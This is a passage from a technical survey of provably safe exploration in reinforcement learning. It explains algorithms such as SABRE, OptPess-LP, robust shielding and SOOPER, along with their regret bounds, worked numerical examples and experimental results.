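A simple approach would be to pursue reward using only actions known to be safe, and ask about any uncertain states that come up. The robot might then rarely visit the states that would teach it most. SABRE separates the two tasks. It works in epochs, and within each epoch it repeats three steps:

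1. It gives itself a reward of 1 for visiting a state in the region of disagreement and learns a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible. It uses only actions known to be safe at the start of the epoch.
2. It follows this policy for a number of episodes and records the states it observes.
3. It asks for the missing labels in those states and discards the candidate rules that the answers contradict.

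Any standard learning algorithm can do step 1, provided it can optimise an arbitrary reward while keeping to the permitted actions. After the last epoch, the same algorithm optimises the real reward.

For episodes of H steps, H epochs are enough. The first epoch determines the safety of almost every action at the first step. The robot can then use the safe ones to reach new states at the second step, and so on.

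If the two assumptions hold and the labels are correct, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action, because the robot takes an action only when it is safe under every remaining rule. Chance affects only the reward. Let U be the highest probability, under any safe policy, of meeting a state whose safety is still uncertain. With rewards of at most 1 per step, this uncertainty reduces the robot's return by at most HU. If H is 100 and U is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1.

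The number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, while the number of labels grows roughly as H² · log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least a hundred times as many episodes but only about three times as many labels. Both bounds also depend on how complex the environment and the safety rules are, and the learning algorithm in step 1 requires additional episodes.

### SABRE in a small test

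Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on an artificial problem with four actions, five-step episodes and 21 hidden states, which the agent saw only through noisy observations. The path with high rewards revealed little about safety, and the agent could learn about safety faster on a path with negative rewards. They compared SABRE with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular learning algorithm that SABRE also used internally. The PPO baseline ignored safety.

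Of its 7,000 episodes, SABRE used 5,500 to learn about safety, 1,000 to optimise reward and the last 500 to follow its final policy. In five repetitions it never took an unsafe action and ended with a return close to the optimum of 2.8. Plain PPO found a similarly good policy but took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE queried only 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is about 280 queries if those pairs include all four actions in every visited state.

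The test supports the safety guarantee more directly than it supports the near-optimality theorem, because only the theorem depends on the number of rounds. SABRE ran the three steps once per epoch, according to the hyperparameters in the 2022 preprint, but the proof calls for about 2,200 rounds when ε = 0.1 and the complexity measure is 21.

The simple approach also performed very well when it could ask questions at the same rate as SABRE. SABRE learned the safety rule accurately in fewer rounds and so found a near-optimal policy sooner, but Bennett and colleagues do not know whether the simple approach ever fails or could have a similar guarantee.

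To check whether the remaining linear rules disagree about an action, the implementation uses linear programming to find the highest and lowest scores they give it. The rules disagree if the highest score is positive and the lowest is negative. The test printed in the preprint also counts a positive highest score and a lowest score of zero as disagreement. A rule with all its weights set to zero satisfies every printed constraint, so the lowest score is never above zero, and actions known to be safe would count as uncertain. An implementation can avoid this by not counting cases where the lowest score is zero.

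Bennett and colleagues say a major limitation is that the class of candidate rules must contain the true one. If the true boundary is curved and all the candidates are straight, the remaining rules may all give the same wrong answer, and the robot will act on it without asking.

### When no safe action is left

The assumption that every state has a safe action is often false. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even an expert driver has no safe action. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, also learns from safe and unsafe labels, but it tries to avoid reaching such states.

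LoBiSaRL gives every state-action pair a safety score, a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Pairs with higher scores are more likely to be safe. The designer must supply a cautious policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, that limits how far the state can change in one step. Because the features change smoothly, the policy also limits how far the score can fall.

The agent takes an action only if its score would stay above a threshold until the end of the episode, even if it fell by the largest possible amount at every step. If the score can fall by up to 0.01 per step under the cautious policy and 50 steps remain, the agent needs a margin of 0.5, and a larger one if it departs from that policy.

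The theorem printed for LoBiSaRL gives the wrong bound on the probability of failure. If each of n steps is safe with probability at least p, the probability of an unsafe step is at most 1 − pⁿ, but the printed formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.99 and 50 steps, the correct bound is about 39 per cent, while the printed one is almost 100 per cent and therefore useless as a guarantee. Keeping the probability below 5 per cent over 50 steps requires a p of about 0.999.

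The test used 100 randomly generated 20 by 20 grids. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. Rewards are given relative to those of an agent that ignored safety.

| Method | Reward | Mean number of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
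| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |

Looking ahead eliminated the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about an eighth. The safety labels came from the kind of model that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the test does not show what happens when that model is wrong.

### Combining similarity with questions

Plaut and colleagues combine ASE's transfer between similar situations with SABRE's use of questions, and they do without both the safe set and the policy that is safe everywhere. Their agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what it would do in the current state before the agent acts. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen.

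Their assumption, local generalisation, is about which actions are good rather than about transition probabilities. If two states are similar, the mentor's action in one must be almost as good in the other. In their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, the agent does not need to know which features make states similar, or how quickly the mentor's advice becomes less reliable as states become less similar. ASE's designer, by contrast, has to specify both the matching and Δ.

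Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with a mentor who starts in the same state, approaches zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks questions. The result holds with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. The comparison follows the agent and the mentor along their own paths, so an agent that gets stuck in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven counts as a failure.

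Progress can be extremely slow. If each state is described by n numbers, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With n = 2, reducing the bound on average loss tenfold takes a million times as many steps. The mentor also has to be present while the agent acts, whereas SABRE avoids this by using offline labels.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends yes-or-no safety judgments to tuning language models. People compare pairs of outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether individual outputs are harmless. The learner never observes a numerical reward or cost, yet every policy it runs during training must satisfy the safety constraints. Each answer is random, with probabilities that depend on the underlying quality, so one answer cannot eliminate a rule as it can in SABRE.

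The leading terms of the bounds grow as 1/ε⁶ for trajectories and 1/ε⁸ for human judgments, so doubling the precision by halving ε multiplies them by 64 and 256, respectively. In tests on an artificial CMDP and a language-model task, the method satisfied the constraints by a margin throughout training. A standard method that adjusts a penalty on violations repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best reward.

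## Optimistic-pessimistic learning: a growing set of safe policies

The methods so far classify states or actions as allowed or forbidden. When safety means a budget on expected cost, this can be stricter than necessary, because a high-cost action may be acceptable if the agent takes it rarely enough. Another family of algorithms therefore applies the safety test to whole policies. The agent keeps a confidence interval for every state-action pair rather than classifying states as known or unknown. The intervals start wide and narrow with visits, and the agent uses them to work out which policies are sure to stay within budget.

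These algorithms learn in episodes of H steps, after which the agent starts afresh. Costs are undiscounted, and the expected cost of every episode must be at most d. The agent begins with one policy it knows to be safe, called the baseline, whose expected cost c₀ is below d. The difference d − c₀ is the baseline's margin.

### Mixing a new policy with a safe one

Suppose the budget is 5 and the baseline costs 2. The agent estimates that a more rewarding policy costs 6, give or take w. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the new policy is over budget, but the agent can still use it in some episodes. Before each episode it draws the new policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost is within budget for every plausible cost of the new policy if

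p(6 + w) + (1 − p) · 2 ≤ 5, which gives p ≤ 3/(4 + w).

| w | Highest plausible cost | Largest permitted p | Expected cost if the new policy really costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 5.0 |

Each episode with the new policy provides data that narrow the interval, so the agent may use that policy more often. The budget applies to the expected cost before the agent draws a policy. If it draws the new one, the expected cost of that episode is 6.

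### How OptPess-LP plans an episode

In 2021, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, presented an algorithm that finds such mixtures without making an explicit draw. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It runs for K episodes (here K is a number, not the set of known states). If the agent has tried action a in state s at a given step of the episode N times, the basic width of its interval is

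β = √(Z/N), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ),

where N counts as 1 for an untried action. Before each episode, the agent does the following.

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transitions from its records.
2. It adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost and a larger multiple of β to each estimated reward.
3. It computes the baseline's cost with these raised figures. If the result is at least halfway from c₀ to d, the agent follows the baseline for this episode.
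4. Otherwise, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those with a raised cost of at most d.

The factor 1 + HS allows for two kinds of error. The estimated mean cost may be wrong by up to β. Each of the S transition probabilities may also be wrong by up to β, and a wrong next state can change the cost of the rest of the episode by at most H, so these errors add at most HSβ. If all the intervals are correct, the raised cost of any policy is at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is safe. This holds for all K episodes at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

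The linear program resembles the one for E4's known states, but has separate visit frequencies for each step of the episode. If the agent chooses between two policies at random, its visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. A single policy that randomises its actions can produce the same frequencies, so the program covers every mixture of the baseline with a new policy.

Adding the uncertainty about transitions to the costs also simplifies planning, because the agent solves an ordinary CMDP with altered rewards and costs instead of the much harder robust constrained problem. However, the raised costs can be far higher than any the agent could actually incur.

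The 10 by 10 gridworld has 100-step episodes and a budget of 10 collisions per episode, with δ = 0.05 and K = 10¹³. The baseline is to stay put, which has zero cost and so the largest possible margin. In step 3, the agent may explore only once the baseline's raised cost falls below 5. That cost is 100 · 10,001 · √(Z/N), with Z about 51, so the agent stands still for about two trillion episodes. Even then, the raised cost of an untried action is about 71,500, although the true cost of an episode cannot exceed 100. The agent can therefore try such an action in only about one episode in 14,000.

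*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) introduced S-OPS, an algorithm that uses this ceiling. S-OPS makes the draw explicitly, takes the baseline's cost as given, and caps the cost it assigns to any policy at the maximum possible in an episode. In the same gridworld, it can run a new policy in one in ten episodes from the start, since 0.1 × 100 = 10.

### Regret and the baseline's margin

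Researchers measure how well such an algorithm learns by its regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy within the budget minus that of the policy the agent used, summed over all K episodes. If regret grows as √K, running four times as many episodes doubles the total regret but halves the average per episode.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K, Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that OptPess-LP's regret is at most

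H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀).

They calculate that the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, which allow the total violation to grow as √K, have a bound of H²√(S³AK). Avoiding violations altogether therefore multiplies the bound by H/(d − c₀). With 20-step episodes, this factor is about 7 when the margin d − c₀ is 3, and 200 when it is 0.1.

Bura and colleagues developed a similar algorithm in 2021, which they first called OPSRL and later DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration). Its bound, as Liu, Li and Yang give it, is

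H³√(S²AK)/(d − c₀),

which is lower by a factor of √S, or 10 in the gridworld. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the bound by a further factor of √H with a variant called DOPE+. When the margin is a fixed fraction of H, this bound is within a factor of about √S of the best possible. In a test on a three-state problem with 30-step episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes.

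The margin appears in the denominator because a baseline whose cost is close to the budget leaves little room for other policies. If the baseline in the mixing example cost 4.5 instead of 2, the permitted share of the new policy would be 0.5/(1.5 + w), which is 0.09 at w = 4 and 0.33 at w = 0. At w = 4, the agent would need about 11,000 episodes instead of 2,700 to collect a thousand with the new policy.

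The same calculation gives the regret bound. Suppose the highest plausible cost of the best policy exceeds the budget by u. To compensate, the agent must use the baseline with probability u/(u + d − c₀). With rewards of at most 1 per step, this loses at most Hu/(d − c₀) per episode. After k episodes, u has shrunk roughly as 1/√k, so the total loss over K episodes grows roughly as √K/(d − c₀).

OptPess-LP needs a large reward bonus for the same reason. The best policy may not yet pass the safety test, so the bonus has to make an uncertain mixture that does pass look at least as good as the best policy. The bonus therefore also contains a term divided by the margin.

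A small margin also makes OptPess-LP use only the baseline for longer at the start. Before it explores, the agent must estimate the baseline's cost to within half the margin. The estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving a small margin makes this initial period about four times as long.

### Searching for a better baseline

The baseline a designer supplies may be much closer to the budget than necessary. If its cost is 4.9 and the budget is 5, its margin is 0.1, but there may be another policy with a cost of only 1. The largest margin that any policy achieves is the Slater constant ζ, which is 4 in this case.

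Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, present MA-OPS, an algorithm that looks for a safer baseline before it optimizes reward. It keeps an optimistic estimate of ζ, the largest margin available, and a pessimistic estimate of the current candidate's margin. While testing a candidate, MA-OPS mixes it with the original baseline by the rule above, so every episode stays within budget. The search ends when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, for example 2.2 and 4.4. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the new baseline.

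Considering only the number of episodes and the margins, the regret bound falls from √K/(d − c₀) for S-OPS to

√K/ζ + 1/((d − c₀)ζ).

In the example, the part that grows with K becomes 40 times smaller. The search adds an amount that does not depend on K. These bounds hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can do substantially better. Suppose that the most rewarding action has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget in one environment, and about 1/√K higher in another. The agent cannot reliably tell these environments apart in K episodes. To be safe in the second, it must choose a different action with probability about 1/(ζ√K) in each episode. It must therefore do the same in the first, where this is unnecessary and loses about √K/ζ in reward over K episodes.

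The search itself causes unavoidable regret for a similar reason. If the agent doesn't know which of two actions is safer, it can try either only rarely while its original margin is small. It therefore incurs regret of about 1/((d − c₀)ζ) before it learns the difference.

### Starting without a safe policy

If the designer can't supply a baseline, the first episodes may have to exceed the budget. Liu, Zhou and colleagues cover this case with a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual. It requires knowing that some policy achieves a cost c₀ below d, but not which policy. The agent penalizes cost, increases the penalty when its estimated cost is too high, and plans by ordinary dynamic programming. It also aims for a budget slightly below d, and reduces this safety margin as it learns.

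The net excess cost, summed over all episodes so far, then never exceeds a fixed limit. But episodes under budget offset those over it in this sum, and the limit is very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is H⁵S³A/(d − c₀)², which is 5 × 10¹⁴ for the gridworld with a margin of 10. Since no episode can exceed the budget by more than 90, an agent that ignored the budget would take more than five trillion episodes to reach the limit.

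*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves a nearly constant limit on constraint violation without such offsetting. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, also uses a safety margin that shrinks over time.

If the cost limit applies to each step instead of each episode, mixing in a low-cost policy cannot offset violations, because an action above the limit counts as a violation each time the agent takes it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe only if its expected cost is below a threshold and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. The paper's algorithm does not start from a safe policy, and its total violation may grow as √K.

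They also show that a safety rule can make learning easier. If the rule excludes an action with very unpredictable results, the agent doesn't need to learn that action's average reward precisely. When the remaining policies have fixed returns, regret grows much more slowly than √K.

### Sample counts and E4's fourth power

Regret bounds also show how many episodes an agent needs to find a good policy. Suppose it stores the policy from each of its K episodes and finally picks one of them at random. The expected shortfall of this choice is the regret divided by K. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm has regret of about √(SAH³K), ignoring smaller terms, so the shortfall drops to ε after about

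SAH³/ε² episodes,

if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε. Up to constants and logarithms, this is the best possible even for problems without a budget.

The bound of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for a final policy that stays within the budget comes from planning with a smaller budget. Lowering the budget by Δ reduces the reward by at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss to ε/2, the algorithm sets Δ = ζε/(2H), and it must then estimate costs to within about Δ instead of ε. Replacing ε with Δ in the earlier bound gives this one, apart from a factor of 4. Choosing Δ requires knowing ζ.

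With 100 states, 5 actions, 100-step episodes, ε = 1 and ζ = 10, the formulas give 5 × 10⁸ episodes if small violations are allowed and 5 × 10¹⁰ if they are not. E4's visit count for each state was 8.6 × 10³¹ in a gridworld of the same size. That figure uses discounting and includes all the constants, so only the rough scale is comparable.

The dependence on ε is easier to compare. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 requires 100 times as many episodes under both of Liu, Li and Yang's bounds, but 10,000 times as many visits in E4. Estimating an average to within ε normally takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The number of visits in E4 is proportional to 1/ε⁴ because E4 requires more accurate estimates of the transition probabilities.

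An algorithm can avoid the fourth power and still be safe during learning. Dividing OptPess-LP's regret bound by K shows that the algorithm needs about H⁶S³A/((d − c₀)²ε²) episodes, which again grows as 1/ε². For the gridworld with a margin of 10, that is 5 × 10¹⁶ episodes, a million times as many as Liu, Li and Yang's stricter bound gives. But every policy the agent has used is safe. Liu, Li and Yang's final policy is chosen at random from several and meets the budget only on average over that choice, so some of those policies can exceed the budget.

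### What restarts make possible

E4 needs prior knowledge to rule out traps before it enters an unknown state. OptPess-LP doesn't need such knowledge, mainly because the agent restarts each episode.

Suppose there may be a pit east of the known row in the gridworld, with a cost of 1 for every step spent in it. In a 100-step episode, falling in incurs a cost of at most 100. With a budget of 10 and a baseline policy that incurs no cost, the agent can try the eastward move in one episode out of ten and stay within budget even if the pit exists. The agent returns to the start when the episode ends.

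An E4 agent that fell into the pit would stay there, and E4's budget would still apply, however unlikely the fall was. Algorithms such as OptPess-LP limit expected cost only from the start of the episode, so the agent can reduce a risk by taking it rarely. They therefore don't need a finite diameter or a place to rest.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on whether the agent can restart after a failure. Suppose a fall destroys the robot, and a designer assigns each fall a cost of 1 and sets the budget at 0.01 per episode. The constraint then allows an average of ten falls in a thousand episodes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a single robot.

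Counting visits to every state-action pair also requires a finite set of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to linear CMDPs, in which rewards, costs and transitions are weighted sums of known features of states and actions. In the paper's experiments, its algorithm never violated the constraint, while an earlier method for linear CMDPs did. The guarantee covers only one constraint. For continuous spaces, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a conservative policy as a fallback.

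### Robust shielding

An agent can also explore a dangerous environment by doing the risky part in a simulator. A shield is a filter between an agent and its environment that blocks unsafe choices while the agent learns. Shields usually require exact transition probabilities, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds one from samples.

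They define safety by a rule about sequences of events, such as "never touch a bomb", and a limit p on the probability of breaking it. Before the agent starts learning, they sample every action in every state in a simulator and compute an interval for each transition probability. These intervals define a set of plausible transition models. They then use robust dynamic programming to compute a risk b(s) for each state s. This risk is an upper bound on the probability of breaking the rule from s if the agent acts as safely as possible and the transitions are the worst in the set.

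The shield also keeps a violation budget, which limits the probability that the agent breaks the rule from then on. The budget starts at p. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The budget for a state s must be at least b(s), and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

For example, suppose the current budget is 0.1. A shortcut leads either to a ledge with a risk of 0.3 or to a road with a risk of 0.02. If the samples show that the probability of landing on the ledge is at most 0.25, the shortcut requires a budget of

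0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.09,

so the shield permits it. The agent can use the remaining 0.01 to raise the road's budget from 0.02 to about 0.033. If it lands on the ledge, it continues with a budget of 0.3, and on the road it continues with 0.033. A filter that applied the same limit of 0.1 in every state would leave the agent on the ledge with no permitted action.

With fewer samples, the upper limit on landing on the ledge might be 0.4. The shortcut would then require a budget of 0.132, which is more than the 0.1 available. But the shield can limit the probability of an action instead of forbidding it outright. If a safe detour requires only 0.02, the agent may take the shortcut up to 71 per cent of the time, since 0.71 × 0.132 + 0.29 × 0.02 is just under 0.1. This is the same calculation as mixing a new policy with a baseline. As more samples narrow the interval, the permitted share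 rises until the shield no longer restricts the shortcut.

The budget keeps the total risk at or below p because its average starts at p and never rises. Once the agent has broken the rule, b(s) is 1, so the budget must also be 1. The probability of breaking the rule therefore cannot exceed the average budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is not needlessly strict. If the values of b(s) are exact and the shield has access to the agent's full state, then for any policy that is safe under every model in the set, the shield permits a policy with the same expected return.

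### Where the samples come from

The safety guarantee covers the agent's learning but not the collection of the samples it learns from. In the experiments, the simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, including dangerous ones. The gridworld has 500 such pairs, so 20,000 samples per pair would make 10 million. If the samples came from a real machine, someone would have to try the dangerous actions first. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee applies to the simulated transitions and extends to the real machine only if the simulator is accurate.

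As with ASE, samples alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible. If a move never causes a fall in 1,000 tries, an interval with a 0.1 per cent chance of error still allows a probability of up to about 0.8 per cent. Over 100 such moves, the worst-case chance of a fall would be more than half. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any outcome that can happen.

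They tested both versions on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a gridworld with bombs and a Pacman game. They compared both with two other shields, one that used the true probabilities and one that used the estimated probabilities as if they were exact.

Both robust shields satisfied the required safety probability. With few samples they were very cautious, and the agent earned less reward. In slippery Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the rewards approached those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The shield that did not account for uncertainty often allowed high rewards from the beginning, but it frequently failed to meet the safety requirement with small and moderate samples.

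These results show that allowing for estimation error matters, but they measure safety only roughly. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiments with three random seeds. Even after 45 episodes without a violation, the true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent.

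## SOOPER: continuous states and a fallback policy

E4 and OptPess-LP both rely on visit counts. When a state is a list of real numbers, such as a car's position, heading and speed, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same one, so every count stays at zero or one. Dividing each quantity into steps would make counts usable again, but six quantities with 100 steps each give a trillion cells.

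Henaff's continuous version of E3 replaced counts with disagreement between models, but it had no safety limits. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), adds a cost budget. The agent learns in episodes and starts with a conservative policy that it can fall back on.

### Uncertainty without counts

SOOPER assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is an unknown function. After n episodes, the agent has a prediction μ_n(s, a) and an uncertainty σ_n(s, a) for every state and action. It treats a function f̃ as plausible if

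|f̃(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n · σ_n(s, a)

everywhere, and if f̃ also passed this test after every earlier episode. The set of plausible functions can therefore only shrink. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains the true f. This set does the same job as E4's uncertainty set.

The uncertainty is small near past data and grows with distance from them. Data from a car taking a bend at 2 metres per second also reduce the uncertainty about taking it at 2.1. This inference needs f to be smooth, so the theory assumes that f changes at a limited rate and belongs to a class of functions defined by a kernel, as in a Gaussian process. The designer must know both the limit on the rate and a bound on how complicated f is. A patch of ice with a sharp edge would break the assumption, because data from the dry side would make the estimated uncertainty on the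 icy side too small.

### When to hand over

The designer also supplies the fallback policy, which Wendl and colleagues call a policy prior. It must keep the expected cost within the budget d under every function that is plausible at the start. It can come from a simulator with a known limit on its errors, or from recorded data.

In each episode the agent follows its own learned policy for as long as a test allows. Let C be the discounted cost of the episode so far. Before taking action a in state s at step t, the agent computes

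Φ = C + γ^t · Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the fallback policy, plus a penalty of λ · σ_n at every step for the model's uncertainty. If Φ is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy until the episode ends.

Suppose d is 5, γ is 0.99, and the agent has incurred a cost of 2 after ten steps. The model predicts a further cost of 1.5 if the agent takes the action and then falls back, and the surcharges add 1. Since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, Φ is 2 + 0.904 × 2.5 ≈ 4.3, which is below d, so the agent takes the action. If the surcharges were 2, Φ would be about 5.2 and the fallback policy would take over.

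At first the uncertainty penalties may be so large that no other action passes the safety test, and the agent just runs the fallback. The data it collects reduce the uncertainty around the fallback's usual paths, so small departures from them begin to pass, and the agent's range gradually expands outward from those paths.

Like OptPess-LP's raised costs, the surcharge saves the agent from searching for the worst plausible model, but the theoretical surcharge is enormous. Wendl and colleagues set

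λ = c̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √k) · β/σ_noise,

where k is the number of quantities in a state, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise, and c̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With γ = 0.99, c̄ = 1, k = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would then add 5.9 to the forecast, which is more than the whole budget in the example.

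### How this differs from E4's escape

E4's switching rule also adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of retreating. E4's agent then plans its own way back to K and later explores again. SOOPER's fallback policy has no known region to reach, and it stays in control until a reset, when the agent can explore again.

As with OptPess-LP, resets replace E4's assumptions about the diameter and a place to rest, but someone has to supply a policy for the whole task. SOOPER also uses predicted costs in its forecasts, whereas E4 assumes the maximum cost for every step in an unknown state. An agent can therefore go further through harmless but unfamiliar states under SOOPER, if its model of those states is good.

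### One objective for reward and information

The agent trains its own policy in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. In this simulated problem, an action that would trigger the fallback ends the episode. This resembles E3's known-state MDP, in which leaving K ends the episode with no reward, but in SOOPER the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would collect from that point. If the fallback would collect 20 and the agent could safely get 30 by continuing, training favours routes that don't trigger the fallback.

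Costs now matter only through these endings, so the agent can train with ordinary reinforcement learning instead of solving a CMDP. At each step it maximises

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ_n(s, a).

The first weight rewards the agent for learning where returns may be high. The second rewards it for collecting data that reduce the surcharges, so that more actions pass the test. Both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so an implementation needs only their sum.

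### The two theorems and random noise

Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode is at most d. The argument works if moves have no random noise, because the forecast then covers the state the agent reaches. With noise, the argument has the same gap as E4's switching rule.

Suppose a robot with an exact model can walk along a ledge. Each step has a 10 per cent chance of a fall with a total cost of 40, and otherwise has no cost. The fallback would walk away from the ledge at no cost. With d = 5 and γ = 0.99, the forecast for one step is 0.99 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.96. This is below d, so the robot takes the step. If it doesn't fall, it has incurred no cost, so the next step passes the same test. But two steps have an expected cost of 7.5, and a robot that keeps walking along the ledge has an expected cost of 36.

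The proof treats the moment of handover as fixed in advance, but the agent hands over precisely when it has reached a bad state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield avoids this by dividing its budget among the possible outcomes in advance, so the robot could not keep repeating the same gamble.

The second theorem limits the regret over N episodes to the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the most information that the data could provide about f. Wendl and colleagues describe this as sublinear, meaning that the average loss per episode approaches zero. That requires Γ to grow more slowly than the seventh root of N, which holds for very smooth functions but not for every kernel.

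The proof also relies on the agent needing the fallback less and less as its model improves, but noise can prevent this. Suppose the best policy has a one in five chance of an unavoidable bump that costs 20, so its expected cost is 4. After a bump, the agent is over its budget of 5 and switches to the fallback, even with a perfect model. In a fifth of all episodes it therefore loses the reward the best policy would have gone on to collect, and the total loss grows in proportion to N.

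### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physics and then let the agent learn under the right physics. The five tasks came from two standard benchmarks and a race-car simulator. In the race-car task, for example, the simulator used to train the fallback policy ignored how the tyres interact with the ground.

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method that also hands over to a backup policy, and with two common CMDP solvers, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which do not guarantee safety during learning. All the methods started from the same prior policy. SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit on every task throughout training. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within the limit. Each cost measurement was usually an average over 128 runs, so individual runs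 may have exceeded the limit.

SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task where its only input was 64 by 64 pixel images, and on a navigation task where its fallback policy came from two million recorded steps of that task. It outperformed all the baselines on the navigation task.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that receives commands 60 times a second and must reach a goal behind three tyres. The penalty for hitting a tyre increases with the car's speed. In five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback and met the constraint throughout. In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback on about ten minutes of real driving, and the car again improved without breaking the constraint. A simulator-trained policy had collected that driving data, so this experiment also relied on training in simulation.

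They also changed individual parts of the algorithm:

- Without the early endings in simulation, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and its costs stayed high on two tasks. With them, it needed the fallback less often as training went on.
- On a navigation task with a smaller goal, a hand-written policy that simply braked also kept the robot safe, but learning was slower. Agents that used a fallback but trained their own policy from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes.
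- Random disturbances of up to an eighth of the range of each action caused no violations, although the fallback policies had trained without them.
- A larger surcharge made the agent meet the constraint more reliably on the pole task, with little loss of reward.
- The weight on information had a best value. Below it the agent explored too little, and above it the agent gave up too much reward.

The from-scratch result suggests that much of the learning speed comes from starting with a competent policy, not only from having one to fall back on.

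### What the neural networks leave behind

In these experiments an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process, and σ_n becomes the spread of their predictions. Nothing guarantees that this spread is calibrated. As in Henaff's ensemble, the networks may all make the same mistake, and the uncertainty penalty then vanishes even though the predictions are wrong. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) uses a similar ensemble and acknowledges that it is hard to verify in real settings whether such a set contains the true model.

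The smoothness constants are also unknown for these tasks, so the formula for λ cannot be applied directly and the surcharge has to be tuned. Tuning is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine the clearest sign that the surcharge is too small would be a violation. The fallback policies also lack a certificate, because their training methods penalise uncertainty without proving that the policies are safe under every plausible model. Finally, the theorems assume that Q and the best policy are exact, while the networks only approximate them. The theorems therefore do not cover the method tested in the experiments, although the theory inspired it.

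### Should the agent expand first?

SafeMDP's successors and DOPE first enlarge what they can certify as safe, then pursue reward. *ActSafe* (2024) does the same in continuous spaces. Its agent seeks only information for a fixed number of episodes, then switches to the task. Yarden As and Andreas Krause worked on both ActSafe and SOOPER, so the disagreement is partly between successive papers from the same group.

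The case for a separate phase is that the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and seeking reward need not enlarge that set. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step at a desk. A workshop beyond a ramp would give 3, but the robot cannot yet certify the ramp. It could learn about slopes on a small incline in its own room. An agent that is optimistic only about reward has no reason to go there, because it already knows that the incline gives no reward. As, Krause and Sukhija likewise wrote in 2024 that expanding the safe set generally requires some form of pure exploration.

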